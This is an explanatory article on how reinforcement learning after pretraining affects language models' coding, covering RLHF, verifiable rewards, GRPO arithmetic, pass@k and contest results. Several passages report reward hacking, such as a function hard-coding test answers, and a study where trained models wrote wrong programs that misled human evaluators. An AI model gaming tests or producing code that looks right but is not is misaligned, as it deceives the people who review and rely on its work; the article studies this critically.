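# What reinforcement learning after pretraining adds to language models' coding and task performance

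## How language models are trained after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers set the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in two phases. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions and writes programs on request.

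Reinforcement learning is one post-training method. The model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Scores on coding tests have climbed as developers have used more reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about why. It might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at using abilities it gained in pretraining. It might also teach the model to pass tests without getting better at the actual work.

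### What each stage optimises

Pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token at every position in the training text. Formally, it maximises the sum of log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where π stands for the model's probabilities. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues text whether or not the user wanted a continuation. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then ran on through internet gambling rules, calendar facts and other scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama model of the same size, answered correctly in two sentences and stopped.

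Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps pretraining's next-token objective but changes the training text. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. This teaches the question-and-answer format quickly. But the objective measures only imitation, so if the example solution uses a loop and the model would have written an equally correct recursive function, the training still pushes it toward the loop.

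Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores the answer as a whole. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that others copied, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The researchers wanted a model that follows users' instructions, which is a different goal from predicting the next token on a webpage. They hired 40 contractors and began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a higher number for answers that people would prefer. Finally, the researchers applied reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with that number as the reward. RLHF therefore optimises a prediction of what the contractors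 would like. If they cannot tell a working program from one that only looks correct, the reward model cannot learn the difference from their rankings.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that takes the prompt and the output and returns a reward r, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. Training maximises the average of r over the model's own outputs. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the program with fixed inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Lambert gives the example of a function fib(n) that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The reward is 1 if fib(0) returns 0, fib(1)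 returns 1 and fib(10) returns 55. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests that pass.

Lambert and the other researchers who coined the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) in 2024 first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The final name fits programming better because a coding problem has many correct solutions, and any of them will pass a test suite. Some incorrect solutions will pass too. For example, a function that only stores the answers for 0, 1 and 10 would earn the full reward on Lambert's three tests.

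### One update, step by step

Suppose developers are training a model on the Fibonacci problem. The current model writes eight programs, which differ because it draws tokens at random according to its probabilities. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A separate machine runs the tests on all eight programs. If two pass, those two each receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0.

The next step has an obstacle in it. Ordinary neural network training follows the slope of an error, and a test result has no slope: after a tiny change to the code-writing network, a given program still passes or still fails. Policy gradient methods get round this by working on the probabilities of the programs instead ("policy" is the field's word for the model that chooses). Write R(y) for the reward of output y. The expected reward J is the sum of π(y | x) · R(y) over all possible outputs to the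 prompt x, and its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, is

∇J = the average, over outputs y sampled from the model, of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

This follows from the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π, which turns a sum over every possible program, too large to compute, into an average over programs the model wrote. The reward appears only as a weight in that average. Because a program's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the update makes each token of a sampled program more likely in proportion to the whole program's reward.

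Raw rewards make for noisy weights, so practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the model would have scored on that prompt anyway. What remains is the advantage, a measure of how much better than usual an attempt did. The algorithm in the 2022 recipe, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with an extra network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network and compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

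Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With two passes out of eight, the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875 over the eight programs, so the standard deviation is 0.433. A passing program therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

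Every token in a program is assigned the program's advantage. In a simplified example, the eight programs are identical except at one point, where two have the correct line "if n < 2" and six have "if n <= 2" (which makes fib(10) come out as 89). The model had given "<" a probability of 25% at that point and "<=" 75%. The update raises the raw score for "<" and lowers the one for "<=". A step of 0.5 on those raw scores, chosen to make the change easy to see, raises the probability of "<" from 25% to about 34%. Real steps are far smaller and act on the model's parameters, so they also change what it does on other problems. The tokens before that point receive two advantages of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel.

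The comparison within a group singles out the choice that mattered only because the programs in this example differ so little. When programs differ in fifty places, every token of a passing program gets the same credit, whether it belongs to a pointless comment or the crucial fix, and only repetition over many groups separates them. GRPO also clips the update, so if developers take several steps on the same batch, it stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved far enough in the wanted direction.

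Many runs add a KL penalty, which is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model from drifting toward strange text that the reward model scores highly. Lambert reports that many RLVR runs leave it out because checkable rewards are harder to exploit and the model can explore further without it.

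After the update, the developers draw new rollouts from the changed model and repeat the process, often returning to the same problems many times. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of fresh rollouts by fine-tuning a small model on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the model as it changed. The two methods performed about equally well early in training. Later, continual sampling did clearly better on both benchmarks, when the changed model's answers no longer resembled the starting model's.

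### Groups in which nothing passes

If all eight programs fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so all eight advantages are zero. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the test results, even if one program was a single character away from working and another was gibberish. Eight passes give no signal either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states the general point that a group contributes through the spread of its rewards, however many of its attempts were wrong.

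| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the table, a lone success is reinforced most strongly because the formula divides by a small standard deviation. Some researchers regard this as a bias toward problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, so they drop the division. Lambert notes that a rare success on a hard problem then counts for less, though it may be the most instructive event in the batch.

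If the model solves a hard problem on 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 8% of the time, and a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, contains one about 47% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, these figures fall to 0.8% and 6%. Larger groups help, but they take proportionally more computing time, and no group is large enough for a problem the model never solves. Partial credit can restore some variation in the rewards, but it also rewards programs that do not work.

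Developers mostly respond by choosing other problems. Many teams sample the starting model before the run, perhaps sixteen times per problem, and keep only the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Others discard uniform groups during training. Both methods save computing time, but they also mean that much of RLVR deliberately trains on problems the model can already solve sometimes. When such a run mostly makes the model more consistent, the choice of problems is part of the reason.

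### From three stages to many specialists

For two years most recipes followed the InstructGPT order of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. The recipes had grown by 2024, when Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then a short stage of RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems central. Even so, its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, or about 5% of the combined total.

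That proportion has since grown at the largest companies. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, Lambert (2026) showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI use their combined computing power. Pretraining falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the shares cover all of the companies' computing, so the 5% here and the 5% for DeepSeek-R1 measure different things.

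The order of the stages changed again in 2026. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judge that recipes changed more in the preceding year than in the three years before it. Several developers now train separate specialists from a shared SFT model, rather than taking one model through every stage. Each specialist, for instance in coding, mathematics or the use of search tools, gets its own heavy reinforcement learning. The developers then merge the specialists into one model by distillation.

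Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. In the older form, the student is trained by SFT on text the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores every token. The score is log π(teacher) − log π(student), which replaces the advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the score is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher 5%, the score is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes using several teachers, with each prompt going to the specialist in its subject.

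Unlike GRPO, this method works when every attempt fails, because the teacher scores each token of a failed program. Yue and colleagues treat distillation as fundamentally different from RLVR because it can give a student reasoning patterns it did not have. Distillation can also preserve most of the specialists' improvement. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student merged from six text and image specialists kept 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method, though all six had branched from the same model. For specialists that share a base model, *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a way to solve for the merged weights layer by layer, without training.

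Merging makes the contribution of reinforcement learning harder to isolate. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a merge of seven specialists with the automatic graders switched off, so no test result entered the objective. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merge of twelve specialists in which the only objective was likewise to match the teachers. The last stage of training such models uses no reward, and any effects of reinforcement learning reach the finished model through its teachers. Comparing the finished model with the SFT model it started from measures the combined effect of specialist training and merging.

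### What a higher score can mean

Most published scores are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The model that solved the Fibonacci problem a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90% on that problem. On a problem with p = 1%, a single attempt will usually fail, but pass@256 is 92%.

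Benchmarks report an average over many problems, and which of two models has the higher average can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while a second has a 60% chance on 50 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the second model leads by 30% to 20%. With 64 attempts, the first solves close to 100% of the problems and the second stays at 50%. The second model is more useful to someone who asks once, but the first has wider coverage, which is the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts.

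Yue and colleagues use pass@k to look for the limits of what a model can do, but they warn that in mathematics a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, and that such accidents count for more as k, the number of attempts, grows. Code is less affected because guesswork almost never produces a program that passes a full set of unit tests. They also warn that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution if k were astronomically large, so k has to stay within a range that is practical to run.

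With these measures it is possible to separate three things that may have happened when reinforcement learning raises a score.

Reinforcement learning may have extended the model's reach, meaning that the model now solves problems it couldn't solve before. Whether a problem was out of reach depends on the number of attempts allowed, because a language model gives nearly every token some probability above zero, and its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is seldom exactly zero. If that chance is one in a million, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 0.1%, so in practice the starting model can't solve the problem. The evidence for new reach is a rise in pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) at large k, on problems where the starting model had a fair number of attempts and failed them all.

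The model may instead have become more reliable on problems it could already solve, which researchers call sharpening. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 60%, pass@1 rises twelvefold, but pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, was already 99.4% and can barely rise. Some sharpening is better formatting. A base model scores zero if it works out the right number but doesn't put it in the place the checker reads, and a little training fixes that without teaching the model any new mathematics.

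Finally, training may make the output look better without making it better. RLHF could produce tidy, confidently presented code that raters like but that does not run. RLVR could produce the function with three stored answers. Pass@k cannot detect either problem because it counts any answer the verifier accepts as correct. Detecting them requires tests that were not used in training, or a person who reads the code and tries it.

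One training run can do all of these at once, and a single benchmark figure does not separate them. Lambert gives the example of a small model, OLMoE Instruct. For its second version, its makers left most of pretraining unchanged and revised only the post-training, and its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The underlying model was clearly capable of more than the first version showed. But because the makers revised the post-training as a whole, the figure does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An average like this also cannot distinguish reach from reliability.

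Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the view that post-training mostly draws out what is already in the base model. The paper *LIMA* makes a stronger claim, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training teaches the model which format to use. Lambert rejects this hypothesis. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can make a base model write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. This is good evidence that post-training changes more than style, but weaker evidence that it adds new capabilities, since a model that had only become more reliable would also score higher. Lambert also doubts that the elicitation theory will hold for the most intensive frontier training, and expects it to remain correct only where post-training is light.

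On long tasks, reach and reliability are hard to tell apart. Suppose a job has 20 steps and every step must succeed. If the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the whole job about 1% of the time; at 98% per step, it completes the job 67% of the time. For a job with 200 steps, the same improvement raises the completion rate from about 4 in 10^20 to nearly 2%. A pass@k test of the whole job would record that as new reach, although the model only became more reliable at each step.

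## Human preference training, exam scores and code that only looked right

The view that reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model's output reads dates from 2022 to 2024, when developers mainly used RLHF, which used a reward meant to represent human approval. Raters strongly preferred the trained models, but the models' exam scores hardly changed. In one experiment, people accepted more wrong programs from a model after RLHF than before it. Since 2025, researchers have questioned both the theory based on these results and the experiment's setup.

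### What the raters preferred

For InstructGPT's reward model, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to one prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model to score the better answer higher, by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

averaged over the pairs. Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 1 amounts to a prediction that a contractor would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 to a prediction of 88%. In a test with the contractors split into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 70%. The contractors themselves agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

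Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers put worked examples into GPT-3's prompt, so a good prompt could supply part of what the training had added. Raters also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over the SFT model of the same size, which had already learned to imitate the contractors' own answers. This comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

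The raters liked InstructGPT's answers partly for their substance and partly for their manner. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The instructions also told contractors to reward humility, and the researchers suspect this is why the model hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

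The training also lowered some benchmark scores. The model lost ground on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". They reduced the tax by adding a last term to the objective:

reward − β · (divergence from the SFT model) + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text).

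This term continues the model's next-token training during reinforcement learning. With it, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, worked less well than adding this term.

Code made up a tiny share of the training data, and the researchers did not measure programming systematically. They did show one example, a question about the purpose of a list in a short function that computes binomial coefficients. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, though it answered the question on about half of its attempts. InstructGPT wrote a clear paragraph of explanation, which the researchers describe as not quite correct. A rater would rightly prefer the paragraph, but that preference would be very little evidence of which model understood the function better.

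### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Some scores changed a lot despite the near-tie. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. In all, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. Some of this is probably noise, because many of the tests are short. The microeconomics test had 30 questions, so the drop was a difference of four answers.

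OpenAI's prompts for these papers contained solved problems with explanations, and the model then wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The solved problems showed the base model the format that RLHF would otherwise have taught it. The tie therefore means that RLHF added almost nothing to multiple-choice scores when the prompt already supplied the format. OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because its way of collecting them favours a model that follows instructions. The comparison also doesn't cover programming, and the report's score of 67.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, is for the base model.

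RLHF did raise GPT-4's score on one factual test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved a great deal after RLHF. So even in this report RLHF changed more than tone, though a model that already had the facts could improve on TruthfulQA by learning not to choose familiar sayings.

Post-training also worsened the model's calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. On a sample of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training.

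The difference between the two training objectives may explain this. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes option A right 70% of the time and option B 30%, and the model answers A with probability q. Pretraining maximises 0.7 · log q + 0.3 · log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7, so the model does best by matching the true odds. A reward of 1 for each right answer averages 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so the rewarded model should always answer A. This is called sharpening. It raises the model's accuracy on a single random attempt from 58% to 70%, but the model loses calibration because its probability no longer reflects that A is wrong 30% of the time. The same reasoning applies when the reward comes from a test suite. OpenAI's exam figures would show little of this gain, because the company sampled most of the explanations at a setting that already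 favours the most likely tokens.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Two months after the GPT-4 report, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment, the training that makes a model an assistant, teaches it little more than a format. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to align a model.

They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, without reinforcement learning, on 1,000 prompts and answers that they wrote themselves or took from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The model also beat a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned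 on 52,000 examples.

A thousand examples cannot contain much knowledge, so it is fair to conclude that this model's knowledge came from pretraining. The hypothesis claims more than that, but the experiment showed only that a little training was enough to make a good assistant, not what more training, or another kind, would add. The win over DaVinci003 does not show how much RLHF adds either, because the two systems started from different base models. The crowd workers judged which response was better without running code or checking answers against a key.

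*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that such judgements can differ widely from measured accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. Yet the imitation models did no better than their base models on MMLU, Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge) or HumanEval, and some scores fell. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

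In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. The researchers had removed coding prompts from the crowd workers' set because they did not think the workers could judge them reliably, so for code the study has a flat benchmark score but no human ratings to compare it with.

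In one exception, the researchers trained only on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions in the style of Natural Questions, and accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply, approaching ChatGPT's. Broad imitation with thin coverage of each subject had failed, but focused training on one kind of task raised correctness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning can only change style.

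Both studies trained models to copy fixed examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so no model tried its own answers and learned whether they were right. The studies support the warning that a model can get a high preference score without gaining ability, whatever the training method, including reinforcement learning. They can't show that rewarding correct answers adds nothing, because neither study tried it.

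Later work has mostly tried to make the hypothesis precise enough to test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early experiments showed only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree. It sets out to estimate how much of alignment is superficial, which those experiments did not measure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is worded too imprecisely. Supporters have offered three different things as evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. Because "knowledge" and "capabilities" were left undefined, critics have been able to attack whichever interpretation suits them. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by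 the length of the shortest program that does a job.

### Wrong programs that people accepted

Imitation can make wrong answers look good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether using reinforcement learning to reward approval does the same. Half of their experiment was about programming.

The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on reference solutions and then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 problems. They hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, to judge programs the model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The students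 had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and were paid more for correct judgments. They did not know which version of the model had written each program.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on tests, after watching how their evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. A program therefore received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, the ones the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Results from the full test suite correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

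The other half of the study used reading comprehension. The model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
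| Reading, reward model from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three, and for programming it started at around 35%. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's, though with so few people the statistical support is thin (p = 0.049). The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the errors did not come from less effort. The rates at which students accepted wrong programs come only from the roughly 100 problems that both models got wrong, so the trained model's rate is not a result of it failing at harder problems.

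Before the reinforcement learning, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote for them, usually three to five, though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the students accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but rejected the starting model's program, which passed 58.3%.

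The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more nested loops and conditions, so students gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests, which the programs passed. The programs also avoided the mistakes that people look for first. One exercise asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can serve a queue of customers paying with 25, 50 and 100 rouble notes. The starting model's program looked back at the previous two customers even when there weren't two, and the students spotted the error at once. The trained model's program, which kept a running count of notes instead, was also wrong but passed all five of its evaluator's tests.

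Wen and colleagues then repeated the training but rewarded only programs that passed the whole APPS test suite. The model's programs were correct more often. Evaluators, judging 160 of the original 250 problems, accepted wrong programs much less often than they had when the model was trained on the two easy tests, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

### Objections to the experiment

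Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard pipeline that produced misleading output without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had meant to build on the study, but noticed that their copy of the reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer held enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

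Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original, it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model and prompts, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to learn, and the model or the prompts must explain some of the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited time and information. Chandna and colleagues answered that Wen's paper never mentions shortening the passages.

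The criticism of the reading task is strong enough that the original figures should not count as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It weakens the programming result less. The code used for the programming experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment. If the run with the full test suite used the same limits, as seems likely, the limits alone cannot explain why its wrong programs fooled people less. They may still have made the effect larger than it would be in a well-built pipeline, and no independent replication with human evaluators has established its size.

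### From approval to test results

Both rewards in the programming experiment came from running code, but they differed in how many wrong programs could receive them. The experiment therefore does not support the conclusion that human approval rewards code for looking right while running the code rewards it for being right.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem. Two are correct, two are wrong but pass the two easiest tests, and four fail even those. Wen and colleagues used PPO, but the GRPO formula makes the arithmetic simpler. If programs earn the reward by passing just the two easiest tests, four succeed, the mean reward is 0.5, and each of the four gets an advantage of +1, so the update strengthens the two wrong programs among them as much as the two correct ones. If programs must pass the whole suite, the correct ones get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, including the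 two that a hurried person would accept.

The easy reward may still make correct programs more common, since they pass the easy tests too. But a program that passes all 34 tests earns no more than one that passes only two, so if the second kind is easier to find, training will mostly produce more of it. An approval reward has the same problem when raters cannot tell a right answer from a plausible one. When they can tell, as with text that invents facts missing from its source, rewarding approval can improve the content of answers. InstructGPT, for example, invented facts less often.

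The exam comparison applies even less to code rewards. It measured how a reward based largely on people's preferences affected multiple-choice scores, so its tie cannot be used to estimate the effect of a reward that depends on the right answer. Correctness rose in the run with the full APPS suite, which is closer to that case. However, this was a single run on a small model, and the rise does not show whether the model solved problems it could not solve before or only solved ones it could already solve more often.

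## Competitive programming from OpenAI's o1 to the 2026 Olympiad

Programming contests suit test-based rewards unusually well because each problem has an exact statement and the organisers hold hidden tests that a program must pass within time and memory limits. In 2022, a small model trained with such rewards solved about 2% of a set of practice problems at the first attempt. In August 2026, an AI system outscored every contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly contest for secondary school students. Reinforcement learning contributed to this, but developers also trained models to imitate stronger ones and had them write hundreds or thousands of programs per problem before choosing which to submit. Published comparisons only partly separate the effects of these methods.

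### Test results as a reward before o1

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a Salesforce code model with 770 million parameters on the APPS exercises. A program earned −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. They added a critic, a smaller network that learned to predict the test outcome from the program's text. Its predictions set a separate weight for each token, so tokens in the same failed program could affect the update differently.

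Training with a mix of SFT and reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 only slightly, from 2.00% after SFT to 2.20%. More SFT alone lowered it to 1.50%, probably through overfitting. Le and colleagues also used a critic during generation to pick promising fragments for the model to continue and promising failed answers for a separate model to repair. That raised pass@1000 from 17.8% to 21.0% without further training of the code model.

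In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama models test results as text. The model writes a program, and software runs it on the public tests from the problem statement. If a test fails, the model reads the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The reward is +1 if the final program passes both the public tests and a hidden set, and −1 otherwise. Training raised the solve rate on CodeContests, a collection of past contest problems, from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 10.5% to 16.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

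Before this training, the models often returned the same program after reading that it had failed. Afterwards they made larger changes and fixed more errors. They repaired far fewer programs when the researchers swapped in error messages from an unrelated problem, so they were using the content of the messages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful conversations from the larger model left the two models at 27.2% and 10.0%, no better than before, so reinforcement learning taught them something here that imitating successful examples did not.

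With a budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, the larger model's gain shrank from 12.6 points to 4.2. Sharpening produces this pattern, though some gain remained. Le and colleagues had seen the opposite on the hardest APPS problems, where the benefit of their training grew as they raised the number of attempts towards 200. These early experiments therefore don't settle whether rewarding test results widens coverage.

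### OpenAI's o1, o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares o1 with earlier and later models on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, and a contestant rated 400 points higher than another has odds of about ten to one of finishing ahead. OpenAI simulated contests held after the models' training data ended. It also tested two systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), each worth 100 points.

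| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | – |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | – |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1807 | 93rd | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 395.64 |

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks, which are easier and harder versions worth part of the points. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote generators that produced 256 random test inputs, and checkers that discarded inputs that broke the problem's rules. Software ran every program on those inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters, because they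 probably implemented the same solution. It then ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and the number of tests the programs failed. It submitted programs from the best clusters, starting with the hardest subtask and moving to another whenever it solved one.

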